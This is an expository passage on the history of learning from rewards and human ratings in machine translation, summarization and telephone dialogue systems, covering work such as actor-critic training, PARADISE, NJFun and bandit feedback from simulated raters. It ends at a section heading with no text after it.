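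A spelling task with practically unlimited data avoided the problem. The system had to restore text in which a program had replaced characters at random. With 30-character strings and a replacement probability of one half, maximum likelihood left 40.9% of characters wrong, compared with 37.6% for REINFORCE with the critic as baseline and 37.0% for the actor-critic method.

On a larger English–French dataset with more than 12 million sentence pairs, combining actor-critic and likelihood training raised BLEU from 29.33 to 30.85 with greedy search. The gain was smaller, from 30.71 to 31.13, with beam search, which keeps several candidate prefixes at each step instead of one. The original model with beam search thus scored almost as high as the model trained with reinforcement learning did with greedy search.

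### Learning without a critic

Other researchers avoided a critic by comparing several texts for the same input. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Shiqi Shen and colleagues adapted an older method to neural networks. The program samples a set of translations, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set, and minimises the average error:

risk = Σ Q(y) × error(y), with Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α.

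Here Q is a translation's share of the probability in the set, and α controls how even the shares are. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score as the error and sets of 20 samples.

Suppose three translations have probabilities of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 and errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. With α = 1, their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the risk is 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.38. This is the set's average error, and it serves as the baseline. Only the second translation has a lower error, so training raises its probability and lowers those of the other two. Researchers often used a much smaller α, such as 0.005, which makes the shares almost equal.

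Bahdanau and colleagues cite a gain from 29.88 to 31.3 BLEU on English–French for this method, which is larger than the gain their own method achieved with beam search. However, this method used up to 100 samples per training sentence, compared with one for theirs.

Steven Rennie and colleagues developed self-critical training for image captions in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). The model writes two texts for each input, one by sampling and one by greedy search, and the greedy text's score is the baseline. Training makes the sampled text more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy text, which is what the system would normally output. According to *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network* (2019), computing the baseline takes only a forward pass through the existing model, so there is no second network to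 train.

### Higher scores and human readers

All these methods could raise the score they trained on. Two experiments then asked people about the results.

Google's researchers first trained their translation system by maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then continued training it on a weighted sum of the likelihood and the expected reward. Because BLEU was designed for whole collections of sentences and works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference, divides that count separately by the total number in the output and the total number in the reference, and takes the smaller result. For example, "The meeting is cancelled" contains ten such sequences, as does the reference "The meeting is off". They share six, so the score is 0.6.

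Reinforcement learning raised a single model's BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but lowered it slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, for English–German. The researchers then combined eight English–French models and asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 ("completely nonsense") to 6 (perfect).

| English–French translations | BLEU | Human rating |
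|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating didn't rise. Google's researchers suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU doesn't measure what people value. The second explanation is plausible. In the table, BLEU rose by 3.35 and the rating by 0.59 between the older system and the neural one. At that rate, a further 0.81 BLEU would add only about 0.14 to the rating, which might not show up in a sample of 500 sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning did nothing for readers. The researchers still left it out of their tests on the company's production data because they doubted that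 it improved real translation quality.

The gap was much larger in the second experiment. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a system on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles and their summaries, comparing maximum likelihood, self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of the two. Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

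| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

People found the summaries from the model with the highest ROUGE score the least readable and the least relevant. The most common fault was a series of broken sentences towards the end. A summary of an article about a Formula One race began well but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the maximum likelihood model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. The fragments contain words from the reference, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether they form sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries almost always grew to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

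The likelihood term in the mixture kept the output close to ordinary English. The mixed model scored 1.3 ROUGE-1 points lower than the model trained on the reward alone, but it received the best ratings of the three. It beat the maximum-likelihood model by only about 0.3 points on both rating scales, and Paulus and colleagues reported no margin of error. An automatic reward could thus be useful when combined with another objective, but a higher score did not guarantee a better text, and the researchers needed human ratings to judge whether a summary was readable.

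### Would any reward have done?

By 2018 reinforcement learning had a good reputation in machine translation. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described it as effective though unstable and reported the best result so far on a standard Chinese–English test. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward had caused such gains.

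Choshen and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning may make already likely tokens even more likely before the model samples a better one, which they called the peakiness effect. After maximum likelihood training, most of the probability lies on a few tokens, so the model mostly samples those. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, training either pushes up a sampled token's probability or gives it no push.

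It can occur even if every text receives the same reward. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reward is always 1. When the program samples the first token, that token's raw score rises in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. When it samples the second, the first token's raw score falls in proportion to 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, as the theory requires. But nine out of ten updates raise the first token's score, and a translation system rarely samples from the same prefix more than a few times, so it often never samples the second token and never makes the larger correction.

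Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translation system. The best token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens that started out most probable earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In their real translation system, when the reference token didn't rank first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Clay and colleagues later ran an experiment with a line from a film, which a program could check, and met a similar limit when success was rare at the start.

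They then trained a German–English system twice, once with a reward based on BLEU and once with a constant reward of 1. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the real reward and to 30.72 with the constant one. The constant reward contains no information about which translations are good, so at least in this system the gain did not depend on that information. The outputs also became more predictable under the real reward. When the researchers subtracted a constant so that the average reward was zero, the system stopped learning, although centred rewards normally speed learning up.

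They objected to minimum risk training on mathematical grounds. It rescales probabilities within each sample, so its updates don't in general lead to the highest expected reward. In their example, which has three possible outputs and one parameter, the best parameter value is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to about 0.560, but the method lacks the guarantee that REINFORCE has.

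If the objection held generally, a system couldn't adapt to its users, whatever ratings they gave, because it would only strengthen outputs that were already likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this in two situations. In one, the reinforcement learning data came from the same TED talks the system had already trained on. In the other, a system trained on a different collection had to adapt to the talks. They computed rewards from reference translations but didn't show these to the system, to imitate a person who gives only a score.

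| BLEU on TED talks, with beam search | Already trained on the talks | New to the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus an average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar data, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point. Choshen and colleagues had run their constant-reward test in this kind of situation, using the same collection for both stages of training, so there was little to learn from any reward. On new data, the reward made a large difference. The constant reward sharpened the output distribution more than any other method, but it made translations worse at the same learning rate as the others and gained only 0.09 points at a lower one, so sharpening can't explain the gains in the table.

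Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute much of the improvement to the negative rewards that subtracting a baseline makes possible. They also found that reference tokens the model had ranked low could move up in its ranking, especially when sampling was more varied, although more varied sampling lowered the BLEU score on the new data.

Their experiments are evidence against the claim that the reward is irrelevant, but they confirm part of the original criticism, since the methods still need a good starting model and improve it little when the feedback adds no new information. BLEU was also both the reward and the test, so the gains don't show that readers would prefer the new translations. Ordinary training on the hidden references reached 29.38, higher than training with any of the rewards. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful where people can score translations but nobody has written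 references. In that setting, minimum risk training, the strongest method in the table, would also require the most human scoring, because it used five translations of every sentence.

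## How did dialogue systems first learn from users' judgements?

Reference texts are of little use for judging a conversation, because many different series of questions can help a caller find the same train, and the best next question depends on the caller's last answer. But the caller can usually tell whether the conversation went well. In the late 1990s, long before anyone used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to write text, researchers who built telephone services began using MDPs to train them on callers' judgements.

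### Each turn as an action

These systems did narrow tasks, such as finding trains or reading out email. A speech recogniser converted the caller's words into text, and a dialogue manager chose the next move, usually by rules that an expert had written. In 1993, Marilyn Walker, later a researcher at AT&T, proposed that a system could learn these rules by reinforcement learning. From 1997, Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert developed a description of dialogue as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), they claimed that one can describe any dialogue system by its states, actions and strategy, and that a few further assumptions about transitions and costs turn this description into an MDP.

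The state is the information the system has about the request, for example that the caller probably wants to go to Milan and hasn't yet named a day. The action is a whole turn, such as asking for the day, confirming the city or searching the timetable. The next state depends on what the caller says and how the speech recogniser transcribes it.

| Part | Turn-level dialogue | Token-level text generation |
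|---|---|---|
| State | A short summary of what the system knows | The prompt and all tokens so far |
| Action | A move such as asking or confirming | The next token |
| Transition | Depends on the caller and the recogniser | The token joins the text, with certainty |
| Markov property | An approximation, because the summary leaves things out | Holds because the state contains the whole past |

Suppose a dialogue system gains 20 points for a successful call and loses 1 for each extra turn, and there is a 70% chance that it recognised the city correctly. If it searches at once, it scores 0.7 × 20 = 14 on average. If it first asks "Did you say Milan?", it loses 1 point. After a "yes", the search scores 20. After a "no", the system asks for the city again, which loses another point and gives it a 70% chance of success, so this branch averages 13. Confirming therefore averages −1 + 0.7 × 20 +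 0.3 × 13 = 16.9, which is higher than searching at once. With a 95% chance that the first answer was recognised correctly, searching at once averages 19 and confirming 18.65, so the system does better by searching at once.

This calculation needs the probabilities of the caller's responses, which nobody knows in advance. Levin and her colleagues used a simulated caller that exchanged meanings, rather than speech, with a travel-planning system. The system learned to collect many of the caller's requirements before searching for flights. The designers chose how to calculate the reward, and it didn't include anyone's judgement of a conversation.

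### Predicting a caller's satisfaction

Setting the costs by hand was hard to justify. An earlier comparison of two train timetable systems had found that one was more successful but took about twice as many utterances, with no way to tell which difference mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed in *PARADISE* to use users' ratings to determine this.

In their method, callers carry out set tasks and then answer a survey about their satisfaction. The researchers measure how well the system exchanged the required details, such as cities and times, with the score

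κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)).

P(A) is the proportion of details that are correct, and P(E) is the proportion one would expect to be correct by chance. With P(A) = 0.795 and P(E) = 0.079, κ is 0.78. They also count costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the survey ratings:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ).

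Here cᵢ is a cost and wᵢ is its weight. N converts each measure into the number of standard deviations above or below its average, so the weights of seconds, turns and success are comparable.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success (κ) a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It excluded the number of utterances, which was largely redundant because it rose and fell with repairs. They used these weights to compare two ways of correcting a misheard departure city. The first was 0.71 standard deviations above average in success but also 0.72 above average in repairs, so its predicted performance was 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28. The second was 0.71 below average in success and 0.94 below average in repairs, which gave 0.45. The second scored higher despite its lower success because repairs mattered more to callers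 in this example.

Once the weights are known, the formula can predict users' satisfaction with a dialogue even when they have not been surveyed. But Walker and colleagues warned against applying one system's formula to other systems or tasks without further tests.

### Predicted satisfaction as the reward

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used such a prediction to train ELVIS, a system that read out email over the telephone. The experiment had four stages:

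1. Seventy-three people made three calls each, 219 in total, while ELVIS chose at random between different ways of leading the conversation, summarising a mailbox and reading out messages.
2. Regression on the callers' survey answers produced a performance formula.
3. The formula's value for each call became the reward in its final state, and all earlier rewards were zero.
4. The program computed the value of each choice from the recorded calls and kept the best one in each state.

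The formula was

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections.

Completion was whether callers reported finishing the task, and recognition measured how much of their meaning the system understood. Interruptions were the rate at which callers spoke over the system, and rejections were the rate at which it rejected their speech as unclear. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in calls left out of the regression. The odd positive weight on rejections may reflect how the measures varied together in these calls, but a learner trained to maximize the formula would be rewarded for rejecting more speech, all else being equal.

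ELVIS learned to lead the conversation with specific questions instead of letting the caller lead, and to read out the first matching message immediately. Six new people then made 18 calls to a version with a fixed policy, in which Walker had simplified one learned choice by using the same kind of mailbox summary throughout. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 40, rose from 27.5 in training to 31.7 in the test, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.047). The average call also lengthened from 312 to 369 seconds, so a reward for short calls might have led to a different policy. The test group was very small, however, and recognition, which had the largest weight, hardly changed (0.82 in training and 0.81 in the test).

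This use of PARADISE had the same basic structure as later reward models, since a function fitted to people's judgements supplied the reward. But the function had only four inputs, all chosen from measures the researchers had defined, and they had to calculate some of these by hand from recordings. Later reward models take the text itself as input and learn which features matter. Many also learned from comparisons, whereas PARADISE learned from ratings.

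The framework remained a common baseline for evaluating dialogue systems, but according to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, people now use it much less because it can't assess more complex chatbots well.

### The NJFun experiment

Walker and three colleagues then ran a larger experiment, described in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002). Their system, NJFun, helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day, and had to choose how open-ended to make its questions and whether to confirm the caller's answers.

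A record of the whole call would have made the state space very large, so the researchers reduced the record to seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. This left 62 states. In 42 of them, the system could choose between two actions, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. Designers usually built a handful of policies and tested each on callers. Singh and colleagues instead evaluated actions within states, so a single call provided evidence about every choice the system made in it.

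They treated each call as a trajectory. Fifty-four AT&T employees who had not worked on the project made 311 calls while NJFun chose at random, and the researchers counted what happened after each action. If the system had confirmed a place 40 times in some state and received a "yes" 30 times, for example, the estimated probability of the corresponding transition would be 0.75. The estimated probabilities P and rewards R then went into the Bellman equation

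Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s. The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A program solved the equation by repeated updates, then picked the action with the highest Q in each state.

The reward was 1 if NJFun searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's instructions, and −1 otherwise. The researchers took it from the system's logs. They also asked callers for their opinions, but used these only for evaluation.

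The learned policy began with "How may I help you?" and asked more specific questions if it failed to get an answer. It asked users to confirm a detail mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the confidence threshold depended on the detail and the rest of the state. Twenty-one other employees tested it in 124 calls. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good.

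| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Score with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Callers' verdict (−1 for "bad" to 1 for "good") | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

The rise in completed tasks narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It came from callers with some practice. Completion increased from 46% to 69% on their third to sixth tasks. On the first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, though this drop could be due to chance.

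Random choices are also a weak baseline. To compare the learned policy with hand-designed ones, Singh and colleagues looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match each policy. The learned policy averaged a reward of 0.67 over 12 such calls. The best hand-designed policy, which always let the caller take the initiative and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls. The difference was not significant, and the 0.67 is probably too high because the program had chosen the policy using the same calls. With new callers, the learned policy also averaged 0.27. The experiment gives good evidence that the method improves on random choices, but little evidence that it beats a good designer.

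Callers' opinions did not improve significantly on any measure. Satisfaction did rise in the ELVIS experiment, where the reward predicted satisfaction. The comparison is only suggestive because the systems and callers differed, but Google's translation researchers later saw a similar result when BLEU rose and human ratings didn't.

### Learning a reward from scores and comparisons

Some conversations have no task that a program could check. In 2010, Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT worked on a "listening agent", whose purpose is to listen to its user. They collected dialogues with users' satisfaction ratings and used them to train a policy in a partially observable MDP.

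Two members of this group worked on what appears to be an early use of preference-based learning for dialogue. Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, estimated a reward function from pairs of dialogues. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs good dialogues to imitate, but learning from preferences can also use poor dialogues as examples of what to avoid.

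Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe Sugiyama and colleagues' work as asking users to rank pairs of dialogues. But Sugiyama and colleagues report in their summary that annotators rated the dialogues and that the preferences were calculated from the ratings. If three dialogues are rated 5, 3 and 2, for example, the program gets three comparisons: the first is better than the second and the third, and the second is better than the third. This avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, but it discards the size of each difference. It also adds no information, even though 100 different ratings yield 4,950 pairs.

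In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016) inferred a reward for each step of a dialogue from the single overall score an expert gave each complete dialogue. The dialogues can come from any policy, good or bad, so an expert can score the logs of a system already in use.

The method is related to least-squares regression, which can divide a dialogue's single score among its steps. Suppose every smooth exchange has an unknown reward q and every misunderstanding an unknown reward m. A dialogue with four smooth exchanges and no misunderstanding scores 8, and one with three smooth exchanges and one misunderstanding scores 4. Then 4q = 8 and 3q + m = 4, so q is 2 and m is −2. With many dialogues the equations won't all hold exactly, and least squares finds the values with the smallest total squared error. This works because the same kinds of step recur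 in different dialogues, whereas full text prefixes rarely recur. El Asri and colleagues proved guarantees for the method, showed that the learned reward leads to a near-optimal policy, and reported that it was suitable for optimising a spoken dialogue system.

### A reward model that asks for feedback

Su and colleagues at the University of Cambridge trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, during conversations with real users. Their system gave callers information on about 150 restaurants in Cambridge.

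The usual reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus 1 per turn, but success was hard to establish. A program can check for it only if it is given the caller's goal. Even in an experiment with assigned tasks, the program's result can differ from the caller's judgement. In one example, a caller who should have asked for a phone number and an address asked only for the number and then called the dialogue a success. Callers' judgements were often wrong too, and many real users didn't want to stay on the line to give one. An earlier solution was to keep only the dialogues in which the program's result matched the caller's judgement, which discarded the rest.

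Su and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the caller's verdict. After each dialogue, the system took these steps:

1. A recurrent network converted the dialogue into a list of 64 numbers. It had learned to do this from 8,565 earlier dialogues without any success labels, by reconstructing each dialogue from its list.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicted the probability that the caller would call the dialogue a success.
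3. If this probability was close to one half, the system asked the caller, and the answer became new training data for the reward model. Otherwise it used the prediction.
4. The resulting reward updated the policy.

The predicted probability was Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where μ is the model's estimate, σ² is its uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1 and σ² is 0, the probability is 0.84. If σ² rises to 3, the probability falls to 0.69. A system that asks whenever the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 would ask only in the second case. It therefore asks most often about unfamiliar dialogues, and asks less as it learns. The model also allowed for noise in the ratings, which limited the effect of a single wrong rating.

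According to Su and colleagues, the method significantly reduced the amount of feedback needed and made policy learning less sensitive to wrong ratings. It was closer to later RLHF than PARADISE had been, because the reward model learned its own representation of a dialogue and kept learning as the policy changed. But it still relied on ratings of single dialogues as successes or failures. Su and colleagues agreed that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores, but thought comparing whole dialogues was impractical in real applications. A caller has only one conversation to judge, so someone else would have to read or listen to two in order to compare them.

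### Small action sets and few dialogues

These methods could not be applied directly to free text. The dialogue managers chose among moves that their designers had listed in advance, and templates supplied most of the wording. NJFun had two options at each choice, ELVIS two or three, and the Cambridge system 20 in total. A text generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 options at every position. In 311 calls, the number used to train NJFun, it could try fewer than 1% of them as the first token.

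Counting transitions also requires states that recur. NJFun's designers recorded so little about the conversation in each state that all but eight of the states with a choice came up at least ten times. So little information would not be enough for writing a translation. Random exploration is hopeless for free text, but it was possible in NJFun because the researchers had written every option so that any combination made a sensible conversation.

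Even the telephone systems had few conversations with people to learn from. In *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) noted that human users could in theory train a system, but that there were typically too many possible dialogues for this to be practical. Many researchers therefore used simulated users, which could supply any number of conversations. But a simulated user could not provide a real user's opinion, so someone still had to define what counted as a good conversation.

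To learn from ratings of free text, a system needed a policy that could already generate text and a reward model that could score wording it hadn't seen before. Neural networks later provided both. When Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to open-ended dialogue in 2019, they started from a trained language model.

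## How did translation systems learn from ratings and comparisons?

By the mid-2010s, translation systems could write free text, unlike the telephone systems. Websites such as Facebook and eBay also provided a cheap source of judgements by letting users rate machine translations from one to five stars. A person who knows both languages can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one, and doesn't need a reference text to do so. From 2015, Stefan Riezler and colleagues at Heidelberg University developed methods for learning from such ratings. They tested these methods first with simulated users and, in 2018, with real ones.

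### One translation, one score

The Heidelberg group called its approach bandit structured prediction. Structured prediction means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a sentence. "Bandit" means, as in a contextual bandit, that the learner finds out only how good its own choice was. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2015), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, repeat four steps:

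1. A source sentence arrives.
2. The system samples one translation according to its current probabilities.
3. The user gives this translation a score.
4. The system updates its parameters and goes on to the next sentence.

The system samples because if it always offered its most probable translation, it would never find out whether another one was better.

The score takes the form of a loss Δ(y), from 0 for a perfect translation to 1 for a worthless one. Training minimises the expected loss,

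L = Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) Δ(y),

where the first sum is over source sentences x and the second over all possible translations y. Minimum risk training has a similar objective, but it scores several translations of each sentence. Here the system gets one score for one translation.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy used an older, statistical type of translation system. It describes each translation by a list of numerical features φ, such as its length or its probability under a language model, and gives each feature a weight w. The update is

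w ← w − γ Δ(y) (φ(y) − average φ),

where γ is the step size and the average is over the system's own translations of the sentence. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in the sampled translation and 2 on average. With a step size of 0.1 and a loss of 0.8, the weight falls by 0.08. With a loss of 0.2 it still falls, by 0.02, although the translation was good. If translations with a low value of the feature are usually bad, however, their larger losses push the weight up by more, so over many samples it moves in the right direction.

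In the experiment, a French–English system built on European Parliament debates adapted to news commentary by re-ranking its 5,000 best translations of each sentence. A program simulated the user by computing 1 − BLEU against a reference the system never received. BLEU rose from 25.79 to 27.05, compared with 28.54 for a system tuned on references from the new domain. Training made 100 passes through 43,194 sentences, so a real user would have had to give more than four million scores.

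The researchers also adapted dueling bandits, a method that learns from comparisons. It makes a small random change to the weights, compares the best translations before and after the change, and moves the weights in that direction if the new translation is judged better. The method reached 27.31 BLEU and learned faster. But it requires someone to judge two translations of every sentence, which Sokolov and colleagues considered twice as expensive and sometimes impossible to ask of users.

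### Learning from pairs of translations

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, studied another way to learn from comparisons. The system samples a pair of translations, y and y′. The loss Δ(y, y′) is 1 if the first is worse than the second, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

L = Σ p(x) Σ p(y, y′ | x) Δ(y, y′).

The first translation comes from the model, and the second comes from the same model with all its weights negated, which ranks translations in the opposite order. If the first translation is worse, the model has ranked the pair wrongly, so the update makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Each comparison changes the translation system directly, without a reward model or the Bradley-Terry formula. Sokolov and colleagues described all their methods as MDPs with a single state, in which a whole translation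 is one action.

They compared this pairwise objective with the expected loss and with a third objective, based on cross-entropy, that should be easier to optimise. In theory, the number of steps needed to reach a remaining error of ε grows with 1/ε for the cross-entropy objective and with 1/ε² for the other two. For an error of 0.01, that is 100 against 10,000, ignoring constant factors and a slight difference in how the error is defined. In practice, however, learning from pairs was the fastest, both in translation and in finding noun phrases, because of the constant factors. The cross-entropy update divides by the probability of the sampled translation, so a probability of 0.001 multiplies the update by 1,000. This made its updates far noisier than those from pairs.

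In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) applied the expected-loss and pairwise objectives to neural networks. A neural system computes probabilities word by word, so it has no simple way to reverse its ranking of whole sentences. It can reverse its ranking of candidates for the next word by negating their raw scores before converting them into probabilities. If "off", "cancelled" and "on" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the reversed probabilities are about 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, most of the reversed probability goes to words that make no sense in that position, so a sentence written entirely this way would be gibberish.

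The researchers therefore reversed the ranking for only one word. To produce the second translation, the program picks a position at random, draws the word there from the reversed probabilities and draws all the other words from the normal ones. For both translations, it computes the probabilities at each position given the preceding words of the system's greedy translation. The second translation is usually slightly worse than the first, but still fairly fluent and related to the source.

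They then adapted a French–English system trained on parliamentary debates to news commentary and to TED talks. A program again simulated the feedback, scoring each translation against a hidden reference with GLEU, the variant of BLEU that Google had used as a reward. The table gives results for systems that split rare words into pieces.

| BLEU after training | News commentary | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
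| Parliamentary debates only | 27.20 | 24.35 |
| Scores, expected loss | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Scores minus their running average | 31.28 | 30.24 |
| Comparisons ("which is better?") | 28.92 | 24.55 |

Subtracting the running average produced the largest gains, 4.08 BLEU points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. On news commentary, further training on the references themselves reached 33.31 BLEU, so learning from scores alone gave about two thirds of the improvement from training on references. The system also lost less of its earlier ability when it learned from scores. On parliamentary debates, its BLEU fell from 31.81 to 29.88, compared with 27.14 after training on the new references.

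Learning from comparisons improved translations only slightly, by at most 1.79 points on news commentary and 0.26 on TED talks, even when Kreutzer and colleagues gave the system the size of the difference in quality. But on news commentary, the comparison system in the table needed only about 14,000 comparisons to reach its best result, while the system with the largest gain used about 755,000 scores. The gains may have been small because of how the program produced the second translation. Comparing a translation with one that contains a single unlikely word may teach the system to avoid that word, but not how to translate a talk better.

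### Coarse, noisy and skewed raters

In all these simulations, the judge was perfectly consistent, and its feedback was the same measure the system had to improve. Nguyen and colleagues made their simulated raters more like people.

They first tried the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues but got no reasonable results, because a user who rates a finished translation provides neither a reference text nor a reward after each word. They replaced it with a critic that predicts only the expected final rating for each prefix. The update for each token uses the user's rating minus this prediction. This method is called advantage actor-critic.

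The simulated raters began with a sentence-level BLEU score between 0 and 1 and distorted it in one of three ways. Coarse raters rounded it to a few levels, as in a star rating. Noisy raters added random errors, whose size the researchers estimated from crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 sentences. The crowdworkers disagreed most about middling translations and least about very good or very bad ones. Skewed raters raised the score s to a power, s^ρ, which made them harsh when ρ was above 1 and generous when it was below 1.

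| Rater | What a true score of 0.3 becomes | Effect on the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.4 with six levels, 0 with two | None with six or more levels, smaller with fewer |
| Noisy, at the human level | Between 0.11 and 0.49 in about two thirds of cases | About 30% smaller |
| Very harsh (ρ = 4) | 0.008 | Up to 35% smaller |
| Very generous (ρ = 0.25) | 0.74 | At most 7% smaller |

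With undistorted ratings, a single pass through about 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 2.82 points for German–English and 1.08 for Chinese–English. When the ratings had only two levels, the gain was still at least one point. These results suggested that a thumbs up or down could be enough and that disagreement between raters would do more harm than a coarse scale.

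However, the simulated noise was easier to handle than real disagreement because its errors were independent and partly cancelled out over many sentences. Real raters may make the same mistake about the same kind of sentence, for example by preferring a fluent translation that leaves something out. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the text. The system had also trained on over 95% of the sentences before, so its gain mainly showed how well it could improve its earlier translations. On new sentences, BLEU rose by 1.82 points for German–English and 0.86 for Chinese–English.

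### A public test with 1.3 million sentences

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised at the 2017 machine translation conference WMT. The participants' systems had learned mostly from news and parliamentary texts and had to translate German product descriptions into English. An online service sent them 1,297,974 sentences one at a time, accepted one translation of each, and returned a BLEU score based on a hidden reference translation.

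The task was hard because Amazon's editors had rewritten many of the reference translations to suit customers, so a literal translation could get a low score. About half of the sentence pairs were originally English-to-German translations, which the organisers reversed to add the kind of noise found in practice.

The organisers added up the scores each system received. Dividing by the number of sentences gives these averages on a scale of 0 to 100:

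| System | Learned from the scores? | Average sentence score |
|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg neural system | No | 17.1 |
| The same, with expected-loss training | Yes | 18.3 |
| The same, minus a running average | Yes | 16.4 |
| Statistical system | No | 17.7 |
| Best statistical system with learning | Yes | 17.4 |
| University of Maryland, adapted to product texts | Basically no | 19.1 |

The system with the highest total hardly learned from the scores. Its developers selected existing training texts that resembled the product descriptions and trained it on those. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* describes this as one of two approaches the Maryland team tried; the other was reinforcement learning.

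Totals put learning systems at a disadvantage because they include the early sentences and the translations a system samples to explore. Over time, the best learners came close to the Maryland system. Still, about 1.3 million scores raised the neural system's average by only 1.2 points, and subtracting a running average, which had helped a lot in the earlier simulation, left that system below its starting average. A neural system trained on the hidden references averaged 60.1, but its training data included the test sentences, so that score overstates what any learner could have achieved.

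### Star ratings and searches on eBay

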